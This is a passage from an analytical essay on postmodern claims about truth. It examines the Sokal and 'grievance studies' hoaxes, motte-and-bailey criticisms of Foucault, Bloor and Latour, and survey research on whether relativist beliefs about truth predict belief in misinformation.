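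The literary scholar Stanley Fish replied in The New York Times with *Professor Sokal's Bad Joke* (1996), which says that none of Sokal's targets would ever deny that the world is real. Fish had a stake in the dispute because he ran the university press that published *Social Text*, though this doesn't make his reply wrong. According to Fish, sociologists of science say that observers produce *accounts* of the world, which depend on the observers' training and abilities, and that people construct the vocabularies but not the world or its properties.

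Shackel calls this a "beautiful example" of a retreat to the trivial truth. But to show that Fish was retreating, Shackel would need evidence that Fish had once asserted the exciting claim, and he contrasts Fish's words only with the doctrines in Sokal's parody.

Fish's article offers better evidence further down, where he compares science with baseball. Balls and strikes, an umpire's two possible calls on a pitch the batter lets go by, are real, but only because baseball has rules. The rule makers could vote tomorrow to give batters a fourth strike. Fish admits that scientists don't vote on facts, but he says that verdicts come from journals and research centers. He adds that the facts of both baseball and science "will be social constructions and be real".

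If "facts" here means accepted statements, this fits what Fish said earlier, but then baseball is a poor comparison. A vote on the rules would change how many strikes a batter gets, but no journal can change what water contains. The comparison works only if science constructs the facts themselves, which Fish had just denied. So he seems to drift toward the bolder claim within a single article. His main conclusion, that studying science doesn't threaten science, needs only the modest claim.

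Fish was also too confident about what Sokal's targets had written. Sokal's *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1997) quotes Latour and Woolgar's statement that reality is "the consequence rather than the cause" of the construction of facts. It also quotes Collins's summary of the relativist approach, on which the natural world has "a small or non-existent role" in constructing scientific knowledge. Sokal adds, fairly, that this may be only advice about method.

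Sokal was more cautious about his hoax than many of his supporters were. He wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the fact that a journal published it. The editors of one rather marginal journal had accepted an article about physics that they admitted they could not understand, without consulting anyone who could. He thought a mainstream journal in the sociology of science would almost certainly have rejected it. He considered the article's content more important, because its silliest passages were real quotations from well-known authors. But he didn't need a hoax to make that point, since he could have published the same quotations in an ordinary article, as he and the physicist Jean Bricmont soon did in a book.

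In *Belittled Magazine*, written thirty years after the affair, the journal's former coeditor Bruce Robbins recalls that the newspapers weren't sure whether they were mocking something postmodern, left-wing, cultural or academic.

### Twenty more papers

In 2017 and 2018 James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian (not Paul Boghossian, who wrote *Fear of Knowledge*) tried something similar on a larger scale. They wrote twenty papers, under invented or borrowed names, for journals in gender studies and related fields. They describe the project in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (Areo, 2018) and blame "critical constructivism", which they define as the belief that many common features of society are constructions by which powerful groups keep their power.

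One paper reported on sexual behavior among dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon. Its fictitious author, Helen Wilson, claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs. The journal *Gender, Place and Culture* chose it as one of twelve leading pieces for its 25th anniversary. When reporters began looking for Wilson, the three had to end the project early.

By then journals had accepted seven of the twenty papers and published four of those. The three had given up on six papers but not on the other seven, although journals had rejected two of those and the three had run out of time to send them elsewhere.

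The project began with a different question, whether highly regarded journals in these fields would publish *obvious* hoaxes. According to Areo, the answer was almost unequivocally no, and the three say they were wrong to expect otherwise. They got papers accepted only after studying the literature and doing what reviewers asked. Lagerspetz (2020), in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, reports that journals with higher impact factors, whose articles are cited more often, were more likely to reject the papers. Papers that claimed to have data did better than those that did not. As the three followed the reviewers' advice, the boundary between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred. In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021), the three agreed that nobody should think of the papers as hoaxes, though they defended their methods.

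The papers were also milder than their authors had reported. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, compared the two:

| What the authors said a paper contained | What Cole found in it |
|---|---|
| A proposal to train men as we train dogs | A comparison that the paper itself calls "purely metaphorical" |
| A proposal to make white students sit on the floor in chains | An invitation to sit on the floor or wear light chains in a voluntary exercise |
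| Passages of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with white people in place of Jews | 211 uses of the word "white", only one of them in a passage that clearly resembles Hitler's |

Cole suggests that the three misremembered their own work, but calls this speculative. Whatever the cause, critics of postmodernism had in these cases advertised a more exciting version of a text than the journal received. A commenter on Shackel's post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre had complained that opponents of postmodernism equivocate as often as its supporters. Shackel doubted this, but granted that it is hard to measure.

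The three sent no papers to a comparison group, so they could not show that these fields have unusually low standards. They concede that the study was not "particularly controlled". Seven acceptances out of twenty would be strong evidence of a special problem if journals in other fields would accept only one in twenty fakes of similar quality, but almost no evidence if those journals would accept six or seven, since reviewers everywhere tend to trust an author's data.

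Hoaxes are even weaker evidence of what anyone believes about truth. An editor can accept nonsense out of carelessness, flattery or trust without thinking that nothing is true. If made-up data improved a paper's chances, the reviewers presumably thought that facts mattered. A hoax provides some evidence if it states the bold claim outright, as Sokal did when he called belief in an independent world a dogma. The editors of *Social Text* evidently did not find that sentence too absurd to print, but their decision can't show what Foucault meant in 1977.

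### Three replies to Shackel

Defenders sometimes say that different people make the bold and the modest claims, so nobody is retreating. Shackel answers that this would clear them of committing a fallacy, since a fallacy has to occur in somebody's argument, but not of holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine. True believers can assert the bold claim while others who profess the same doctrine defend it with the modest one.

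That depends on whether the people involved share a doctrine. Suppose a shopkeeper hands out a leaflet saying that a herbal tea cures arthritis, and when a doctor objects, the shopkeeper says only that a warm drink is comforting. The doctor can fairly complain if the shopkeeper keeps handing out the leaflet, but not if the shopkeeper has told everyone that it is wrong. Similarly, it is unfair to blame Bloor for Latour's claims, because Bloor has criticized Latour in print for confusing relativism with a denial of the material world. Shackel puts many authors under one label, so he needs to show in each case who endorses whom.

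David Gibbs's argument in *Is There Room for the Real World in the Postmodernist Universe?* (2000) has the same difficulty. He argues that postmodernism wavers between a relativism that would make research pointless and a moderate view that Marx, Mannheim, Max Weber and George Orwell had already stated. He quotes radical sentences from a wide range of authors, but a group can contain both radicals and moderates without any of its members wavering. Even if the moderate view is unoriginal, that is no reason to think it false.

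A second reply is that authors may redefine a word as long as they keep to the definition. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase perfectly still does no work on it, because "work" requires movement. This technical sense is harmless, but a physicist who used it to argue that porters don't deserve their wages would be cheating. Shackel objects that Foucault plainly wanted readers to think he had a theory of truth, since otherwise he had no reason to use the word "truth". The word surely made his remarks more exciting, but physicists didn't need to call their quantity "work" either, and a badly chosen term is not necessarily deceptive.

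Bloor doesn't always keep to his definition of knowledge. Sokal notes that nine pages after giving it, Bloor writes that our natural faculties produce "a mixture of knowledge and error". Here he uses "knowledge" in its ordinary sense, because he contrasts it with error, and an error can be something that everybody endorses. No important conclusion seems to depend on this lapse, but it shows how hard it is to keep using a common word in an unusual sense.

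The remaining reply is that a slogan shouldn't be read as a thesis. Westphal's "The truth is that there is no Truth" would be a perfect Troll's Truism if he didn't explain it at length, especially since he first presented it in a lecture, where listeners couldn't hear the difference between "truth" and "Truth". Gibbs considers a charitable reading of this kind, on which postmodernists deliberately overstate their claims to get attention.

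This reading fails if the author argues from the slogan. Jean Baudrillard's *The Gulf War Did Not Take Place* is about the propaganda and television coverage of the 1991 war, and its title could be read as an exaggerated way of saying that viewers had no idea what was going on. But in a passage that Gibbs quotes, Baudrillard notes that the estimated share of Iraq's military potential destroyed went from 20% to 50% to 30% within a week, and concludes that "There is nothing to believe". The changing figures are a good reason to distrust all the estimates, but they don't show that there was no fact about how many tanks had burned.

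Even when Shackel's diagnosis is correct, it proves less than he thinks. He calls it "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. If a salesman says a car never breaks down and then, when a customer objects, says it is fairly reliable, the customer has caught him exaggerating, but the car may still be fairly reliable.

### Checking which claim an author needs

A reader can check whether an author's conclusions depend on the bold claim, rather than guess whether the author is sincere. One way is to write out both meanings of the ambiguous word and try each throughout the argument.

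Sokal does this with a rule from Latour's *Science in Action* (1987), which says that because the settlement of a controversy causes "Nature's representation", we can never use "Nature" to explain how scientists settled it. If both terms mean scientists' representation of nature, the rule is obviously true, since the theory that scientists finally agree on can't explain how they came to agree. If "Nature" means the world itself, the rule is bolder, but the reason given no longer supports it. Astronomers wrote Newton's theory into their textbooks, but the planets' movements could still have helped to persuade them. Sokal also suggests a milder reading, as advice to sociologists who are not competent to judge the scientific evidence.

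The table applies the test to the main examples.

| What the author says | What the author concludes | Does the conclusion need the bold claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Foucault: truth is a system of procedures. | We should detach truth's power from present forms of domination. | No. Institutions can change while the facts they investigate stay the same. |
| Bloor: knowledge is whatever people take to be knowledge. | Sociologists should explain all accepted beliefs, true or false. | No. |
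| Bloor: truths are a social class, like banknotes. | Beliefs are not true because they correspond to reality. | Yes. |
| Latour: Nature cannot explain how a dispute ended. | Explanations of scientific agreement must leave the world out. | Yes, unless this is only advice for people who cannot judge the evidence. |
| Fish: scientific facts are constructed and real. | The sociology of science is no threat to science. | No. |
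| Baudrillard: the Gulf War did not take place. | There is nothing to believe. | Yes. |

The test gives different results for two of Bloor's arguments, so it is better to apply it to each argument separately than to an author's work as a whole.

Readers should also check that the bold claim is in the text. Shackel quotes Derrida as writing "The text is all and nothing exists outside of it", but the English translation he cites has "There is nothing outside of the text". That sentence is still striking, but it doesn't include the claim that the text is all.

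We can also test an author's method on an everyday case. Sokal imagines a man who runs out of a lecture hall screaming that a herd of elephants is stampeding inside. To explain his belief, we would look into the hall, because the explanation depends on whether the elephants are there. Bloor can allow this, since he says that the causes of belief need not all be social. Anyone who takes Latour's rule literally would have to explain the man's belief without mentioning the elephants.

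## Do people who doubt objective truth believe more falsehoods?

In 2016, the year of the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election as US president, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. The word describes politics in which feelings and personal beliefs influence people more than facts do. Some philosophers blame postmodernism for this kind of politics. Daniel Dennett told The Guardian in 2017 that what the postmodernists did was "truly evil" because they had made it respectable to be cynical about truth and facts.

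To show that he was right, we would need evidence that doubting objective truth makes people worse at telling true from false, and that people learned this doubt from postmodernists. Psychologists have studied how beliefs about truth correlate with belief in falsehoods, but they know much less about where people get their beliefs about truth.

### Did politicians learn it from philosophers?

The philosopher Lee McIntyre made the charge at greater length in his book *Post-Truth* (2018). *Crisis of Authority*, a critical article, quotes his "first thesis of postmodernism", that there is no objective truth. The second thesis, which McIntyre associates with Foucault, is that any claim to truth merely reflects the politics of the person making it. He calls universities one of the "saddest roots" of post-truth.

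Some people outside universities picked up these ideas. Mike Cernovich, who promoted the false story that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had read postmodernist theory in college. He said that if everything is a narrative, people need alternatives to the dominant one. But his remark doesn't show that reading the theory made him less careful with facts.

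McIntyre's two theses are also a poor summary of Foucault, who said that by "truth" he did not mean the truths that people discover. This doesn't fully answer McIntyre's charge, because if thousands of students left college believing that Foucault had shown there is no truth, they could have done the damage McIntyre describes even though they had misread Foucault.

A better reply is that politicians and companies didn't need postmodern theory. In 1954 American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Foucault's first major book, on the history of madness, didn't come out until 1961. McIntyre himself treats the tobacco campaign as a model for later science denial. Postmodernists may still have made such tactics more respectable, as Dennett said, but nobody has measured how much difference that made.

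*Crisis of Authority* adds that opponents of post-truth are attacking postmodernism, a familiar enemy from the American culture wars. That history may explain why they chose this target, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Michael Shermer, replying to an essay by McIntyre, questions the alarm about post-truth and maintains that people are not nearly as gullible as some believe.

### Latour's second thoughts

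Latour, who had argued that scientists construct facts, raised a similar worry about his own work in a 2004 essay, "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" He had read about Frank Luntz, a strategist who advised Republicans to keep emphasizing the "lack of scientific certainty" about global warming. Latour had also spent years drawing attention to the lack of certainty in science, and he wondered whether he had been foolish. He feared that extremists were now using arguments about social construction to destroy evidence that could save lives.

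He also saw an uncomfortable resemblance between conspiracy theories and the kind of criticism he and his colleagues taught. Both distrust what people say and then look for hidden powers behind it. He said his aim had always been to get closer to facts. He still wanted critics to examine science, but to study what it takes to establish and protect facts instead of only debunking them.

Luntz's advice was about certainty, not truth. A politician can follow it by saying only that the scientists might be wrong, without claiming that truth is relative or that scientists make the climate. Every fallibilist agrees that scientists might be wrong, so the most modest of the five claims is also open to abuse.

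The abuse also depends on the premise that we should not act on a claim until we are certain of it. If a doctor is 95% sure that a lump is cancer, the patient would be foolish to refuse treatment because of the other 5%. Fallibilists have a particular reason to reject this premise, since they think no belief is ever certain.

### Is Foucault a source of truth denial?

Prozorov (2019), in *Why is there truth?*, defends Foucault by drawing on a lecture course from 1981. Foucault wondered why Stoic philosophers wrote at length that sex belongs only in marriage when many people of their time apparently lived that way already. He concluded that reality never fully explains why people make true statements about it. For example, the fact that the sky is blue doesn't by itself explain why somebody says so. People also have to start treating a subject as one on which statements can be true or false,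 and they might never have done so.

Prozorov therefore contrasts Foucault with truth denialists, who say there are only opinions. Foucault held that truths exist, although they did not have to. He also studied what expert knowledge does to people without reducing it to political or private interests, while denialists dismiss experts as speaking only for those interests. Prozorov thinks denialism suits authoritarian governments especially well. If every opinion is as good as any other, nobody can object that the government's opinion is false.

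The contrast is less clear than it looks, because by "truths" Prozorov often means *discourses* of truth, or bodies of statements that people put forward as true. His examples include the old medical theory of the four humours. A denialist can agree that such discourses exist and still dispute whether any of them is right, and Prozorov says that Foucault did not try to verify or refute them. Prozorov's reading makes it hard to call Foucault a cynic about truth-telling, but it doesn't show how Foucault would have answered someone who denied that vaccines work.

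Prozorov doesn't want to restore the authority of truth either, because he doubts it was ever secure. He follows Foucault's account of Athens, where every citizen had an equal right to speak but not everyone who spoke told the truth. Democracy needs people who tell the truth but exposes them to constant challenge from people who don't.

### Where scientific institutions are weak

The Palestinian political thinker Azmi Bishara argues that postmodern criticism does a different kind of harm in Arab countries. Postmodernists were criticizing societies with rich universities, independent laboratories and a long tradition of appealing to universal reason. In the societies Bishara has in mind, governments spend very little on research and often censor it, and people use the latest imported technology without adopting the scientific thinking behind it.

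Bishara says that people in these societies already judge an analysis by asking "Whom does this analysis serve?" A Parisian critic who asks this question may be challenging a confident scientific establishment. Bishara fears that where no such establishment exists, the same question protects religious and communal authorities from criticism. He compares this to authoritarian governments borrowing radical criticisms of liberal democracy to defend having no democracy.

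Bishara is arguing about likely effects and does not measure them. The argument is plausible, though, because suspicion of a source is most useful to people who can check its claims elsewhere. If a newspaper shows that a drug company paid for a trial, doctors in a country with many laboratories can consult other trials. In a country with one state laboratory, the same discovery may leave doctors with nothing better than rumor. But when the government controls the only laboratory, people also have more reason to ask whose interests its findings serve.

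### What the surveys found

The most influential survey research comes from Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*. They used a 2015 survey of 510 American adults to develop three short scales, each with four statements that people could agree or disagree with:

- *Truth is political*, with statements such as "Facts are dictated by those in power".
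- *Faith in intuition for facts*, with statements such as "I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not".
- *Need for evidence*, with statements such as "A hunch needs to be confirmed with data".

In October 2016 they gave the scales to another 630 people and asked them about seven conspiracy theories. About 46% believed that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy, and 15% thought that the moon landings were fake. People who thought truth was political or who trusted their intuition believed the theories more, and people who wanted evidence believed them less. Religious fundamentalism, political identity and education together explained 22% of the variation in conspiracy belief. Adding the three scales raised this to 42%.

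That is a large increase for social science, but the questions overlap. The statement "Facts are dictated by those in power" is itself close to a conspiracy theory, so we should expect people who think that secret groups control the government to agree with it.

Garrett and Weeks ran a separate survey on four ordinary factual questions, which overlap less with the scales. They measured beliefs about truth in September 2016 and asked 629 people about the facts in November. The table gives standardized coefficients, so −0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale were typically 0.20 standard deviations less accurate, allowing for ideology, education, media use and the other factors in the model.

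| | Human influence on climate | Muslims' views on violence against the West | Weapons of mass destruction in Iraq | Vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is political | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Faith in intuition | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Need for evidence | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Conservatism | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.06 (not significant) |

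These effects are small. On Muslims' views, for example, −0.20 is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The three scales together explained only another 3% to 6% of the differences between people. But the effects don't seem to merely reflect people's politics, since they rarely depended on whether a person was liberal or conservative.

Garrett and Weeks count a belief as accurate if it best fits the available evidence, which is strictly a test of whether the belief is justified, not whether it is true. *What's wrong with misinformation?* criticizes researchers in this field for assuming that they, or the authorities they rely on, can simply tell truth from falsity. The criticism has some force for beliefs about Kennedy's death, since a US House committee concluded in 1979 that there probably had been a conspiracy, but very little for beliefs about the moon landings.

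Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Do you really believe that?*, cite recent research suggesting that some people who endorse conspiracy theories in surveys do so insincerely. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* raises the possibility that others agree with almost any statement. This tendency can't explain all of Garrett and Weeks's results. People who agree with everything would also score high on need for evidence, yet high scorers on that scale believed fewer conspiracy theories. On the four factual questions, respondents also had to choose a point between two opposite statements, so they could not simply agree.

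Rudloff and Appel, in *When Truthiness Trumps Truth* (2022), tested whether the same three scales predict how well people tell accurate news from fake. In October 2020 they showed 668 Americans six accurate and six fake Facebook-style posts, and asked how accurate each was on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated the accurate posts 3.72 on average and the fake ones 2.70. The gap was smaller for people who thought truth was political, trusted their intuition or cared little about evidence. Measuring this gap is a better test than counting false beliefs, because someone who dismisses all news as lies would believe no fake posts but would rate the accurate ones just as low.

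Rudloff and Appel also measured people's general tendency to pursue their own advantage at others' expense. People with more of this tendency were more likely to hold all three beliefs and were worse at telling the posts apart. Perhaps such people find it convenient to think that facts are only a matter of power, and would think so without any influence from philosophy.

### Personal truth and cultural truth

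The 2017 scales don't directly measure whether people believe truth is relative. Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson did measure this, in surveys of about a thousand Swedes and more than 400 Britons (Linköping University, 2023). They separated *subjectivism*, the view that whatever a person feels to be true is true, from *cultural relativism*, the view that truth depends on a person's culture or group. They also asked people how meaningful they found sentences that sound deep but are nonsense. A well-known example from an earlier study is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

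Subjectivists were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, find meaning in nonsense, and keep their beliefs when facts contradicted them, even after the researchers controlled for analytical ability and political orientation. The results for cultural relativists were mixed, and Galaxus's report on the study describes the links with conspiracy belief as weak or absent. The difference matters for the charge against postmodernism because Foucault and Lyotard tied standards of truth to societies and practices, and neither suggested that a person's strong feelings could change the facts.

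The British subjectivists were also more dogmatic, which surprised the researchers. People who think that everyone has their own truth should, in theory, tolerate other people's, but those who treat a feeling as proof have no reason to reconsider when somebody else produces evidence. This kind of subjectivism can therefore make people more certain of their beliefs.

Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson (2025), in *The role of truth relativist and realist views in bullshit receptivity*, replicated the links between subjectivism, receptivity to nonsense and belief in conspiracy theories. They also found that people who believed truth is relative passed on more false claims about science and fewer accurate ones.

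*That's not my truth!* (Avendaño, Holford and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to politics and religion, using a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents with more relativist beliefs supported democracy less and trusted election results less. The survey also identified two groups with a highly politicized idea of truth, one of Democrats and one of Republicans, each about 17% of the sample. Both groups were more willing to accept political violence against the other party, and in many respects they resembled each other more than they resembled the rest of their own party.

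In the Netherlands, Julius März, Ann-Kathrin Arui and Bastiaan Rutjens developed a scale for belief in personal truth, called "Youniversalism". According to the University of Amsterdam's *Youniversalism measures growing reliance on personal truth* (2026), people who considered themselves more spiritual scored higher on it and trusted science less. Rutjens says that spiritual people often look for truth inside themselves or in personal experience. They could easily have acquired this idea without the influence of postmodern thinkers such as Derrida.

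### Which claim do the questions measure?

A statement can distinguish relativism from fallibilism only if fallibilists who reject relativism would disagree with it. The table shows whether some of the statements meet this condition.

| Statement | Nearest of the five claims | Could a fallibilist who rejects relativism agree? |
|---|---|---|
| "What counts as truth is defined by power" | Justification relativism | Yes, as a complaint about whom people believe |
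| "Scientific conclusions are shaped by politics" | None, since it is about the causes of belief | Yes |
| "My initial impressions are almost always right" | None | Yes, if they think highly of their own judgement |
| "I need to be able to justify my beliefs with evidence" | None | Yes, and so could most relativists |
| "What is true depends on the context" | Truth relativism | Yes, if they are thinking of sentences like "It is raining" |
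| "The truth comes from within" | Truth relativism, with each person as a framework | Hardly |
| "A statement can be true in one culture and not in another" | Truth relativism | Perhaps, if they are thinking of statements about manners |

None of these statements expresses truth denial or fallibilism. Trust in one's gut is closer to the opposite of fallibilism, because people who say their first impressions are almost always right think there is a truth to find and that they are unusually good at finding it. The finding that they believe more conspiracy theories is therefore evidence against overconfidence rather than doubt.

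The psychologist Deanna Kuhn (not Thomas Kuhn, the historian) developed a theory of stages that distinguishes doubt from relativism. *Absolutists* see knowledge as certain and objective. *Multiplists*, who usually reach this stage in adolescence, notice that even experts disagree and conclude that all opinions are equally right, which is something like equal validity. Education for Thinking's *Knowing as Opinions* describes their mistake as inferring that every opinion is right because everyone has a right to one. *Evaluativists*, the closest of the three to fallibilists, accept that knowledge is uncertain but still think that some views are better supported than others.

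Kuhn, Cheney and Weinstock, in *The development of epistemological understanding* (2000), proposed that people tend to go through these stages in a regular order across different subjects, such as taste and values. To find out which stage people have reached, researchers describe a disagreement between two characters, Robin and Chris, and ask two questions about it. Education for Thinking's *How Can Epistemological Understanding Be Assessed?* gives the questions. The first is whether both characters could be right, and people who say no count as absolutists. Those who say yes are then asked whether one could be *more* right. They count as multiplists if they say no and as evaluativists if they say yes.

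These questions don't quite match the theory. Suppose Robin says a rock is three billion years old and Chris says it is two billion. A geologist might answer, "They can't both be right, and I'm not certain which of them is." The test would classify the geologist as an absolutist, along with people who are certain of everything, because it treats believing that only one answer can be true as believing that knowledge is certain.

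*Mechanisms of Epistemic Change* (2018) summarizes studies in which people who thought that knowledge claims need weighing were better at combining information and keeping track of sources than people who thought that knowledge was purely subjective or people who thought it was simply true or false. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) reports that people who scored low on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs, were more likely to accept misinformation, mainly because they were worse at telling it from the truth. Open-mindedness is a habit rather than a theory of knowledge, but we would expect it of someone who took fallibilism seriously. The evidence therefore gives us some reason to worry about the belief that truth is purely subjective, but no reason to worry about admitting that we could be wrong.

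### What caused what?

Correlations among survey respondents don't show that beliefs about truth cause false beliefs, let alone that academic theory caused either. Someone might read that the government created AIDS, believe it, and only then decide that those in power dictate the facts. Or he might hold both beliefs because institutions have treated him badly and he distrusts them. Garrett and Weeks measured beliefs about truth two months before the factual beliefs in their second survey, but people could already have held those factual beliefs for years.

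An experiment would be better evidence. Aspernäs and her colleagues tried one in 2025. They wanted to change people's beliefs about truth and see whether their judgement changed too, but they largely failed to change those beliefs, so the question of cause remains open. Garrett told PsyPost that researchers still had much to learn, including where beliefs about truth come from.

In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, Levy (2023) attributes false beliefs to the sources people depend on. Most people can't test a vaccine themselves, so they have to trust somebody. Even someone who firmly believes in objective truth will end up with false beliefs if the only sources they trust are wrong.

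In Garrett and Weeks's surveys, the idea that truth is political was slightly *less* popular among people with more education (correlations of −0.11 and −0.08) and more popular among conservatives (0.22 and 0.17). If universities were the main source of the idea, we might expect it to be most popular among graduates and on the left. But the correlations are weak, and ideas taught in a seminar can reach people who never attended one, as Cernovich's career suggests.
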